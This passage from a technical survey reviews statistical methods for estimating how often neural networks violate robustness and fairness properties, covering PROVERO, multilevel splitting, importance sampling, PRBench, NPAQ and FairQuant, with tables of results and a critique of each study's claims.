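Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 image classifiers. For each image, it checked whether the adversarial density, the share of inputs within a fixed distance that get the wrong label, was below a threshold. Thirty-three of the networks classify handwritten digits and have up to 88,500 hidden nodes. The other five are standard classifiers for ImageNet photographs and have 15 to 50 million hidden nodes. With a threshold of 0.01% and a gap of 0.1 percentage points, PROVERO needed about 80,000 draws per image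 for the digit networks and averaged 30 seconds per run. With the threshold and gap both at 0.1%, it needed about 658,000 draws and 33 minutes per image for the ImageNet network VGG16. It gave no verdict for fewer than 5% of the digit queries and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet queries.

The traditional verifier ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the digit networks, it left more than half of the queries undecided once each pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. PROVERO returned a result for over 95% of the queries that ERAN left open, but it solves an easier problem. A "yes" from PROVERO means that random changes rarely alter the label, though the region may still contain many counterexamples. Baluta and colleagues also use repeated threshold tests to define adversarial hardness, a robustness measure discussed in a later section.

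ProCerDCL replaces the series of intervals with a single stream of draws. It computes a confidence interval at regular checkpoints and stops as soon as the whole interval lies either at or below θ or above θ + η. Each checkpoint adds another chance of error, so using ordinary 95% intervals would not guarantee 95% confidence overall. ProCerDCL therefore divides the error probability among the checkpoints or uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that are all correct together with the chosen probability. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a procedure with a series of intervals like PROVERO's needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws.

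ProCerDCL also has a stricter guarantee than PROVERO. When the rate lies between θ and θ + η, PROVERO may give either answer, while ProCerDCL counts both as errors and is meant to abstain. Li and colleagues applied it to compilers, programs that rewrite a network to run faster and can change its rounding. They tested how often the compiled network labels slightly altered inputs differently from the original network. With a threshold of 0.1%, 817 of 840 checks passed, 4 failed and 19 were inconclusive.

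Whatever its stopping rule, a test based on independent draws needs many of them to show that violations are rare. To conclude that the violation rate is below 0.1%, with an error probability of 1%, it needs at least 4,600 draws, even if none is a violation. For a threshold of one in a billion, it needs 4.6 billion.

### Reaching rare violations in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting can estimate much smaller violation rates than plain sampling because it records how close each input comes to breaking the property, not only whether it does. The idea goes back to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on how particles pass through material, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

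The method needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to a violation and reaches 0 when the property fails. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues take the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the right one. The probability of reaching a score of 0 is then a product of larger probabilities:

P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ 0 given score ≥ the last level before 0)

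The levels L₁, L₂ and so on rise towards 0. The method chooses them as it goes:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level so that the best-scoring 10% of the inputs reach it. The first factor is 0.1.
3. Discard the other 90%, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps, rejecting every step that would take it below the level. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which each position depends only on the one before. It spreads the copies over all the inputs that reach the level.
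5. Set the next level from the new scores, and repeat until at least 10% of the inputs are violations. The share of violations at that point is the last factor.

If seven levels each contribute a factor of 0.1 and the final share is 0.3, the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 33 million. With 10,000 independent inputs per level, each factor of 0.1 has a relative error of 3%, and the estimate has a relative error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 5 billion draws for the same accuracy.

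Moving the copies takes most of the computation. With 1,000 steps per copy, as in the main experiment of Webb and colleagues, seven rounds take 70 million runs of the network. But a violation rate ten times smaller adds only one more round, while plain sampling would need ten times as many runs.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. The benchmark has 500 properties, and traditional verifiers had already established that 172 have counterexamples and 328 do not. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, and both methods found none for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain sampling run about 3 minutes. For the more common violations, where plain sampling is reliable, the two methods'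 estimates agreed closely.

On a much larger image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, and its estimates agreed with plain ones that took about an hour. Webb and colleagues also used splitting to track a network during robustness training, which the next section covers.

### Why an estimate of zero proves nothing

A positive estimate from splitting comes with actual violations, so anyone can confirm that the property fails, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that it holds. If a property has no violations, the levels approach 0 without ever reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop the run and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. The true rate may be positive but smaller than the cut-off, or the counterexamples may have no volume, like the single point x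 = 0.5 in the earlier example.

The running estimate can also fall below the cut-off when the true rate is well above it. Splitting is unbiased only if the score varies continuously over the inputs and the copies spread perfectly over each level. With too few steps, the copies stay close to the survivors they came from. Webb and colleagues needed more steps for colour photographs than for digits, which have about a quarter as many input dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore affects splitting, although it doesn't affect plain sampling.

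The score can also lead the search away from violations. Suppose a large group of safe inputs scores just below 0, while the only violations lie in a small, distant region surrounded by very low scores. After a few levels, all the copies are among the safe inputs, and none can cross the low-scoring area to reach the violations. A trojaned network could behave like this if its output changes only when the whole trigger is present.

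Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, gave splitting an explicit error guarantee. Their version discards only the lowest-scoring input at each step and replaces it with a moved copy of another. If the moves are perfect and there are n inputs, the number of steps before every input is a violation follows a Poisson distribution with mean n × ln(1/p). With two inputs and a true rate of 10⁻³⁰, the mean is 138 steps, and the search lasts longer than 167 steps only about 1% of the time. A network therefore passes the test if the search is still running after 167 steps, with an error probability of about 1%. For a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, 64 steps are enough.

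This method is fast because each step takes only a few dozen runs of the network. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet50, with a critical rate of 10⁻¹⁵, it averaged about 1,200 to 1,500 runs and 26 to 34 seconds per image, depending on how much the pixels were allowed to change.

The guarantee depends on the moves being perfect, and a test on ACAS Xu casts doubt on this. Tit and colleagues ran 225 checks with a critical rate of 10⁻⁵⁰ and compared the results with a complete verifier's. Their method passed all 107 cases the verifier had proved safe, but it also passed 9 of the 112 the verifier had rejected. The method made the same decisions in ten repeated runs.

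Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical rate that was still too high. This seems unlikely for networks with five inputs. A cube that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of a five-dimensional region has sides 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range, which is finer than single-precision numbers can generally resolve. More likely, the search got stuck among high-scoring safe inputs. In that case, lowering the critical rate further would not help much, but a search with more inputs or longer moves might.

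### Better scores and better places to sample

Later methods mostly try to guide the search better. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. Plain splitting does not use gradients, although they are quick to compute.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-written score with a learned one. They train a second network to place failures and normal inputs in different regions of an internal space, and score each input by how close it lies to the failures. For misclassified digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times lower than with standard splitting, even after they tuned the standard method. They also apply SCARCE to language models, which a later section covers. Learning the score requires a set of known failures, which may be hard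 to collect when failures are very rare.

SCARCE has a guarantee that remains valid if the user stops the run early, but it limits only overestimates, and a safety argument needs protection against underestimates. The guarantee extends the argument behind CountingProVe's lower bound. If no level overestimates its factor on average, there is at most a 5% chance that the running estimate is 20 or more times the true value at any level.

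Importance sampling, which doesn't need levels, draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which violations are common, and weights each violation by p(x)/q(x) to correct for this. Suppose all the violations lie in a region that holds 0.1% of the probability. If 40% of the draws from that region are violations, the overall rate is 0.04%. Estimating this rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 150 draws from inside the region, or about 250,000 from the full distribution.

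The difficulty is finding the region to sample. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, suggest using a verifier to compute a region that provably contains all the violations, then sampling only inside it. They published the proposal without experiments. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, find the regions worth sampling with adversarial attacks, which are programs that search for counterexamples. Their estimates were accurate on digits and small photographs, but the method depends on the attack succeeding and can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

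Large inputs can make the estimate unreliable because the weights multiply across dimensions. If p and q differ by a factor of 1.1 on each of 784 independent pixels, the weight of a single image can be as large as 1.1⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³². A few draws with enormous weights then determine the estimate.

Vehicle controllers often have fewer inputs, but each test simulates a whole journey. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) trains a neural network to choose the sampling distribution for tests of autonomous vehicles, a method that needs 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The paper also warns that rare failures lead to underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. If the distribution never produces one type of failure, the estimate is stable but too low, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial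 Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee for finite samples by extending a standard inequality to weighted draws.

Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, are a newer way to produce failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains one to generate sensor errors that cause a car to crash at a four-way intersection, using far fewer samples than plain simulation. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that steering such a model towards failures is an exact form of importance sampling. In principle, one can therefore estimate the failure rate by weighting the generated failures.

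*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two guided methods to a commercial self-driving truck system, and both found failures where plain sampling had found none. Adaptive stress testing, which learns disturbances that cause a failure, needed very few simulations, but its failures tended to follow a single pattern. A diffusion-based method took more computation and found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur. Variety matters for estimating the failure rate because an estimate based on one pattern leaves out the probability of all the others.

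## What does the share reveal about robustness?

Researchers have used violation rates to measure the robustness of digit classifiers, ACAS Xu networks and networks during training. They have strong evidence that violations are common, but many of the differences they report between networks are smaller than the measurement error.

### Flipping pixels in handwritten digits

Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ, their counting tool for binarized networks, on four digit classifiers. They shrank each image to 10 × 10 pixels and made every pixel black or white, so the smallest possible change is flipping one pixel. For 30 random test images, they counted how many variants each network mislabels.

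The table gives the average share of mislabelled variants. The "up to 2 flips" column covers every variant with at most two flips, and each other column covers variants with exactly the number of flips in its heading. Where NPAQ ran out of time on some images, the number in brackets shows how many images the average covers.

| Network (nodes per internal layer) | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
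|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100) | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| B (50, 20) | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| C (100, 50) | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% (26) |
| D (200, 100, 100) | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% (29) | 21.2% (26) | 38.7% (13) |

Mislabelled variants are common. On average, the four networks mislabel about one in eight variants with at most two flips. Even if every count were 1.8 times the true value, the most NPAQ's tolerance allows, the share would still be about one in 14. Random noise could therefore cause errors even without an attacker.

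The comparison between networks is much weaker. Baluta and colleagues write that network A has fewer mislabelled variants than the other three for up to five flips, but in their table network C has fewer for up to four flips. They also write that network D, the most accurate, has the most mislabelled variants. This is true only at five flips, where NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 images.

Network D's rate jumps by 17.5 percentage points between four and five flips, while the other networks' rates rise by 4 to 8 points. The jump may partly reflect which 13 of the 30 images NPAQ finished. The 17 missing images could have any rate from 0 to 100%, so the average over all 30 could be anywhere from 16.8% to 73.4% (a calculation that isn't in the paper). That range includes the rates of the other three networks.

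### Did adversarial training make the networks worse?

Adversarial training adds variants that the network mislabels to the training data, with their correct labels. It is meant to make a network more robust, but earlier research had suggested that binarized networks might be more robust without it. Baluta and colleagues tested this by retraining each of their four networks twice, once with variants prepared in advance and once with new variants generated during retraining to replace half of each batch. They saved each model after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and again after five, which gave 16 retrained models.

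The table shows the average number of mislabelled variants per image, with at most two flips.

| Network | Original | In advance, 1 epoch | In advance, 5 epochs | During retraining, 1 epoch | During retraining, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| B | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| C | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| D | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

Eleven of the 16 retrained models have more mislabelled variants than the original network. Baluta and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original networks are more robust.

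NPAQ's guarantee doesn't support that conclusion. At the default tolerance, it distinguishes two counts only if one is more than 3.24 times the other. The paper doesn't apply this test to its results. The largest ratio in the table is 961/518 = 1.86, so none of the 16 comparisons passes. The guarantee for these averages is weaker still, because each combines 30 counts, any of which may miss its range.

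Baluta and colleagues could reply that NPAQ's actual errors seem to be only about 10%, judging by their test with different tolerances. If every average in the table is within 10% of the truth, a ratio of 1.21 is enough to separate two models. By this standard, nine of the 11 increases are large enough to count as real, and none of the five decreases is. This again is not the paper's own calculation. The test also used three formulas about bias in income predictions, so the errors on robustness formulas could be larger.

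Exhaustive testing could have given these counts exactly, without estimation. An image with 100 pixels has only 5,051 variants with at most two pixels flipped, so running all 20 networks on every variant of the 30 images would take about five minutes at 10,000 runs a second.

Exact counts would still leave the effect of adversarial training uncertain. If retraining were equally likely to raise or lower the count, at least 11 of 16 models would get worse about 10% of the time. The evidence is weaker than 16 independent trials would provide, because four retrained models share each original and the models saved after one and five epochs come from the same run. Retraining also changed the networks in other ways. For example, network A's accuracy rose from 76% to between 82% and 84%.

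### Intervals too wide to rank ACAS Xu networks

Marzari and colleagues used CountingProVe to measure how often ACAS Xu networks break property φ2, under which "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. They highlight five networks:

| Network | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2-1 | 0.45–5.01% |
| 2-3 | 1.23–4.21% |
| 2-4 | 0.74–3.43% |
| 2-5 | 1.67–4.10% |
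| 2-7 | 2.35–5.22% |

Network 2-7 violates the property on at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers. Marzari and colleagues also express this bound as at least 23,547 violations, but the rate is more useful because a finer grid would give a much larger count for the same network.

One of Marzari and colleagues' main reasons for counting violations was to choose the safest model, but these intervals don't show which model is safest. All five contain the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so the five networks could have identical violation rates. So could all 34 networks in the full set, whose intervals share the range from 2.35% to 2.50%. The researchers don't mention either overlap.

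In the full set, 32 of the 34 lower bounds are above zero, so violations are widespread. One of the two exceptions is network 3-3, which satisfies φ2. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in 74 seconds, but CountingProVe's upper bound on the violation rate is still 2.54%.

Random sampling would probably rank many of these networks. For a network with a true violation rate of 3%, 100,000 random inputs give a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 percentage points wide, compared with an average of 2.8 points for CountingProVe. Only networks with very similar rates would then remain indistinguishable.

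### Robustness to larger changes can fall during training

Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting to follow one digit classifier through training. They trained it normally for 100 epochs and then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's method, which aims to make networks provably robust. The method computes a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for a slightly changed image, and reduces the worst loss in that region. The allowed change per pixel grew from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 of these epochs, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

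At several points, Webb and colleagues estimated the violation rate around 50 test images for three sizes of change:

- For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the network was already mostly robust before the special training began.
- For changes of up to 0.2, training made it more robust.
- For changes of up to 0.3, its robustness began to fall after about 20 epochs.

If the allowed change grew steadily, it was about 0.046 at epoch 20, so the decline began while training covered only changes much smaller than 0.3.

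A verifier that only answers yes or no could easily have missed this decline. Wong and Kolter's method can also prove that no counterexample exists near an image, but it ran out of GPU memory for changes of 0.2 and 0.3. For changes of 0.1, it produced proofs only from epoch 32 onwards.

This experiment shows that training for small changes doesn't always help with larger ones, but it covers only one network, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A falling robustness curve also may not matter in practice, because splitting can measure violation rates so small that one could grow a thousandfold and still be negligible.

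### Ranking 229 image classifiers

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 image classifiers, using seven datasets and ten network designs. For each network, the study added random noise to the pixels of the test images that the network labels correctly, and measured how often the label stayed correct.

The table shows four versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The violation rates are for uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel. The last column gives the share of all test images that the network still labels correctly when Auto-Attack, a strong set of attacks, searches for a counterexample.

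| Training | Accuracy without noise | Violation rate, noise 0.03 | Violation rate, noise 0.12 | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 46.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 44.0% |

PGD (projected gradient descent) searches for a mislabelled variant in many small steps. AT-PR runs this search from several starting points and trains on the variant surrounded by the largest region of other mislabelled variants. An epoch takes 160 seconds with AT-PR, 30 with PGD training and 3 with standard training.

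These differences are large enough to rank the training methods. At the higher noise level, PGD training cuts the violation rate to about a tenth of the standard network's. With Gaussian noise at the 0.12 setting, the PGD network fails 8.5% of the time, while even a network trained on Gaussian noise fails 29.5% of the time. The PGD network also remains robust to noise four times larger than the changes used in training, unlike the network that Webb and colleagues followed.

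The results seem to contradict what Baluta and colleagues found for binarized networks, but the two studies used different attacks. Baluta and colleagues generated their variants with the one-step fast gradient sign method. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, tested both attacks on a larger classifier for the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. At a noise scale of 0.2, the violation rate was 93.8% with standard training, 94.7% with one-step adversarial training and 41.0% with PGD. At a scale of 0.1, however, one-step training lowered the rate from 74.5% to 60.8%. The weaker attack may therefore explain part of the contradiction, although binarization could matter too.

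The *PRBench* ranking also depends on its denominator. The violation rates leave out images that a network mislabels without noise, and PGD training makes such errors more common. Multiplying the accuracy by the share of labels that survive the noise gives the share of all test cases that are correct both before and after it. *PRBench* doesn't report this figure, but its data give the following results:

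| Training | Correct before and after noise of 0.03 | Correct before and after noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.5% | 79.5% |

An engineer who expects only light noise should therefore prefer the standard or noise-trained network, even though the PGD network has the lowest violation rate of the three. Under heavy noise, the PGD network is the best choice.

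Violation rates can also distinguish between agents that act over time. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) studied networks that steer an agent around obstacles on a grid. These networks have memory, so the same position can lead to different moves depending on what came before. The violation rate is the share of possible memory states from which the agent makes a move that leads to a collision. With 99% confidence, it was 13.4% ± 1.05 points on an 8 × 8 grid and 1.4% ± 1.0 points on a 4 × 4 grid, a clear difference. On a 16 × 16 grid it was 0.8% ± 2.6 points, which is too imprecise to compare with the 4 × 4 result.

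### Retraining to lower the rate

*PRBench* suggests that there may be little practical need for methods designed to lower the violation rate, because ordinary adversarial training already lowers it so much. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir nevertheless propose one, called probabilistic adversarial training (PAT). It uses gradient steps with added random noise to search for mislabelled variants close to the original image. It then gives slightly less weight to the variants with the highest loss, so that extreme cases don't dominate training.

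They justify the method with a bound on the violation rate. The paper writes it in terms of a distance between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving Markov's inequality:

violation rate ≤ (average loss on noisy inputs) / (lowest loss of any mislabelled input)

The loss here is −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For a mislabelled input, q is at most ½, so the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the average loss on noisy inputs is 0.07, the violation rate is therefore at most about 10%.

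Lowering the average loss lowers this bound, but that doesn't explain why training on adversarial variants works so well. Training on plain random noise lowers the same average more directly, yet it does worse than PGD in *PRBench*. The evidence for PAT is therefore mainly experimental. The table compares PAT with PGD and MART on the larger CIFAR-100 classifier. MART is an older form of adversarial training that puts more weight on mislabelled images.

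| Training | Accuracy without noise | Violation rate, noise scale 0.2 | Correct under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.6% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| MART | 42.6% | 33.5% | 24.7% |
| PAT | 50.0% | 32.9% | 17.3% |

PAT lowers the violation rate by 8 percentage points compared with PGD and keeps accuracy about the same, but it makes the network easier to attack. MART achieves nearly the same violation rate without making the network easier to attack, but it loses 7 points of accuracy. At half the noise scale, PAT's advantage over PGD nearly disappears, with violation rates of 7.7% for PAT and 7.9% for PGD. A developer who selected models by violation rate alone would choose PAT and could overlook its weakness under attack.

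### Where the violations are and what causes them

An average violation rate can hide a small group of images with very high rates. For the standard network in *PRBench*, the average at a noise level of 0.03 is 2.36%, but 89.8% of the images have a rate of at most 1%. Those images contribute at most 0.9 percentage points to the average, so the other 10.2% must account for at least 62% of all violations, with an average rate of at least 14%. This calculation isn't in the paper. It suggests looking at what the 10.2% have in common before retraining the whole network.

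Marzari and Marchesini coloured each cell of the 8 × 8 grid by its violation rate and found that the agents were most likely to fail in certain positions near obstacles. An engineer could use this map to add training runs that start from those positions. The overall figure of 13.4% doesn't show where the failures occur.

Some violations also matter more than others. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) criticises safe-or-unsafe verdicts for treating marginally unsafe actions and severe risks alike. A violation rate has the same weakness if every violation counts equally. A robot that often passes slightly too close to a wall could have a higher violation rate than one that occasionally drives into it.

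To find the cause of violations, researchers need to change one part of the training and measure the rate again. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir did this by removing the weighting step from PAT. The violation rate of the larger CIFAR-100 classifier rose from 32.9% to 36.0%, and they conclude that the step is essential. But the rate for the smaller ResNet-18 on the same dataset stayed at 40.2%. The weights are also almost equal at the paper's example setting, where a variant with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of a variant with no loss. The 3-point difference may therefore come partly from chance variation between training runs, which repeated runs with different random seeds could test.

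## What does the share reveal about bias?

Suppose a network that screens job applicants accepts a man and rejects a woman whose record is otherwise identical. This pair proves that an applicant's sex can change the decision. It doesn't show how often that happens or whether men usually benefit, since the network might favor the woman in another pair.

Traditional verifiers can find such pairs. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) joined two copies of a network, gave both copies the same person's data except for one attribute, and searched for an input on which the copies disagreed. An exhaustive search could also prove that no such input exists, but it often takes too long. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) built a similar double network for the verifier α,β-CROWN, which found counterexamples within seconds. Their own tool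 found counterexamples in all 32 networks they tested, so a yes-or-no answer can't tell these networks apart.

### Individual and group fairness

Individual fairness requires that similar people get the same decision. In the strictest version, two people are similar if they differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. An input x breaks the property if changing its protected attribute, which gives x′, changes the network's prediction:

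violation rate = share of inputs x for which N(x) ≠ N(x′)

Looser versions also treat people as similar if their other attributes differ slightly. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) points out that this makes counterexamples inevitable whenever a decision depends on a continuous attribute. If a bank lends to people who earn at least $40,000, a man who earns $40,001 gets a loan and a woman who earns $39,999 doesn't, even if the bank ignores sex. A traditional verifier would therefore return SAT for almost any useful classifier. The paper's definition reduces this problem by ignoring the classifier's low-confidence predictions.

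Group fairness requires similar outcome rates across groups. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, write one version for hiring as

Pr[hired | minority] / Pr[hired | not minority] > 1 − ε

If a company hires 30% of minority applicants and 50% of the others, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6, which fails group fairness for ε = 0.1. No single applicant's result can show this failure, because a minority applicant could be rejected whether the ratio is 1 or 0.6. Testing for group fairness therefore requires measuring or bounding proportions.

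### How often income predictions change

Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to measure individual fairness on the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 census records with attributes such as age, education and occupation. They trained binarized networks, with the same four designs (A to D) as their digit classifiers, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They changed one attribute at a time, from married to divorced, from female to male, or from White to Black, and counted the inputs for which the prediction stayed the same. The table shows the remaining share, for which the prediction changed.

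| Network | Marital status | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% | 10.8% | 15.1% |
| B | 23.4% | 25.1% | 20.2% |
| C | 27.5% | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| D | 18.2% | 16.1% | 17.8% |

On average, the prediction changed for about 19% of inputs. Every possible combination of attributes has equal weight in this share, including some that no real person has.

Two more counts give the direction of the change. One covers the inputs for which the predicted income rises from low to high, and the other covers those for which it falls. The paper's table and its text disagree about marital status. The text says that changing "married" to "divorced" tends to raise the predicted income in every network, but the table has more decreases than increases. For race, the text lists network B among those that favour each direction. The text and the table agree on four results:

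| Network | Change | Prediction rises | Prediction falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Female to male | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| D | Female to male | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| A | White to Black | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| D | White to Black | 5.8% | 10.4% |

Networks A and D have opposite biases on sex, although Baluta and colleagues trained them on the same data. A single counterexample from each could easily have failed to reveal this, since both networks have violations in both directions.

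NPAQ's guarantee confirms only one of these four directions, network A's result for sex, where the ratio of 4.4 exceeds the required factor of 3.24. The other three ratios are between 1.6 and 1.8. If the actual errors are about 10%, as repeated counts for network B suggest, all four directions are correct.

The three shares for a given network and attribute should add up to 100%, but NPAQ estimates each count separately, so the totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%. Totals this close to 100% suggest that the large counts of unchanged predictions are roughly accurate. They are a weaker check on the small counts, because a share of 10% could be wrong by a quarter and change the total by only 2.5 percentage points.

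The directions also connect individual fairness to group fairness. If men and women have the same distribution of all other attributes, then

Pr[high | male] − Pr[high | female] = (share that rises) − (share that falls)

where both shares refer to changing female to male. For network A, the difference is about 7 percentage points in favour of men. If 10% of predictions rose and 10% fell, the two groups would have equal rates, even though sex decided the outcome for one input in five. Equal group rates therefore don't imply individual fairness.

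### How FairQuant certifies parts of the input domain

NPAQ works only on binarized networks. FairQuant, the tool by Kim and colleagues, handles full-precision ReLU networks by cutting the input domain into boxes, like the bounding methods described earlier. The difference is that it analyses each box twice, once for each value of the protected attribute:

1. Compute a range that contains every output for the women in the box, and another for the men. An output above 0 means "accept".
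2. If both ranges lie above 0 or both lie below 0, every person in the box gets the same decision after a change of sex. The box is certified as fair.
3. If one range lies above 0 and the other below, the decision changes for everyone in the box, which is therefore certified as unfair.
4. Otherwise the box is undecided. Split it along the attribute that seems to affect the output most, judged by the network's gradients and the width of each attribute's range, and repeat.

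Men and women in a certified fair box always get the same decision as their counterparts. Both ranges are computed separately for each box, so pairs in different boxes may get different decisions. A standard robustness proof over the whole domain would have to show that everybody gets the same decision, which is false for any useful classifier.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which gives 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same record. Over the whole domain, the output ranges from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so the first attempt is inconclusive. FairQuant then splits the domain by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 and 1.0 to 2.36, both above 0, so FairQuant certifies those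 12 pairs as fair. Another split certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3, so at least 60% of the domain is fair.

Running the network on all 30 pairs gives the exact answer. The decision changes for 6 pairs, a violation rate of 20%, and in each of them the network accepts the woman and rejects the man. (One of the six depends on a tie, an output of exactly 0, which the network treats as a rejection.)

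### What FairQuant found

The 32 networks use four datasets to predict whether a bank's client will accept a marketing offer, whether a German borrower is a good credit risk, a person's income (from the Adult data), and whether a defendant will reoffend (from the Compas data used in US courts). The table gives the range of results for each dataset.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Networks | Hidden nodes | Certified fair | Certified unfair | Undecided | Time |
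|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (age) | 8 | 18–300 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 s |
| German credit (age) | 5 | 9–124 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult (sex) | 12 | 10–200 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| Compas (race) | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97.3–98.2% | 1.8–2.7% | 0% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant finished 27 of the 32 networks in less than a minute. An earlier tool, Fairify, usually reached its limit of about half an hour per network and found counterexamples in only 20 of the 32. It certified at most 0.03% of the domain for 11 of the 12 Adult networks, but 99.0% for one small German credit network, almost as much as FairQuant's 99.7%. Fairify translates the network into logical formulas and solves them exactly, which takes much longer than computing loose ranges. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Fairify, because it was designed to give yes-or-no answers, and Kim and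 colleagues worked out the percentages from its output.

The certified shares are lower bounds on fairness, so they give upper bounds on the violation rate. Except on Compas, the lower bound on the violation rate is zero to the precision reported, even for the Adult network where FairQuant found 71,012 counterexamples. That network's violation rate could be anywhere from just above 0 to 81%.

The width of this range comes partly from FairQuant's stopping rule. After 15 splits, FairQuant tests up to ten random people in each undecided box. If the decision changes for any of them, it has found a violation, and it stops splitting the box and leaves all of it undecided, although further splits could reveal how common violations are there. Kim and colleagues write that allowing more splits would improve the results.

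FairQuant can't rank most of these networks. It certified 91% of the domain for one Adult network and 19% for another, but the second could still have the lower violation rate. Random sampling would rank them better, as with the ACAS Xu networks, but FairQuant provides a proof for each box it certifies. If a person's data falls inside that box, changing the protected attribute alone would not change the decision.

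The Compas results are exact and allow a ranking, from 1.76% to 2.72%. They include by far the largest networks, but the small input domain makes these easier to verify than their size suggests. Each counterexample accounts for 0.16% of the domain, which suggests that the domain contains only about 625 pairs. Checking every pair would give the same exact rates with very little computation.

### Exact rates for tree ensembles

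Zhao and colleagues extended this kind of measurement to tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees and are widely used for data about people. Each tree applies a series of tests such as "is income below $30,000?", so an ensemble divides the input domain into boxes where the prediction is constant. Their tool, BoxQTE, uses a solver to find pairs of boxes that have different predictions and differ in the protected attribute. It then computes which inputs in one box have a counterpart in the other. Adding up these regions gives the exact violation rate, and stopping early still gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds.

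On ensembles of 50 trees, BoxQTE found the exact rate for all 25 combinations of dataset and property tested, in 131 seconds on average. Three versions of FairQuant's splitting approach, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to trees, found it within ten minutes in 5, 6 and 9 of the 25 cases. BoxQTE depends on the boxes that trees create, so it doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. Its running time also grows steeply with the number and depth of the trees.

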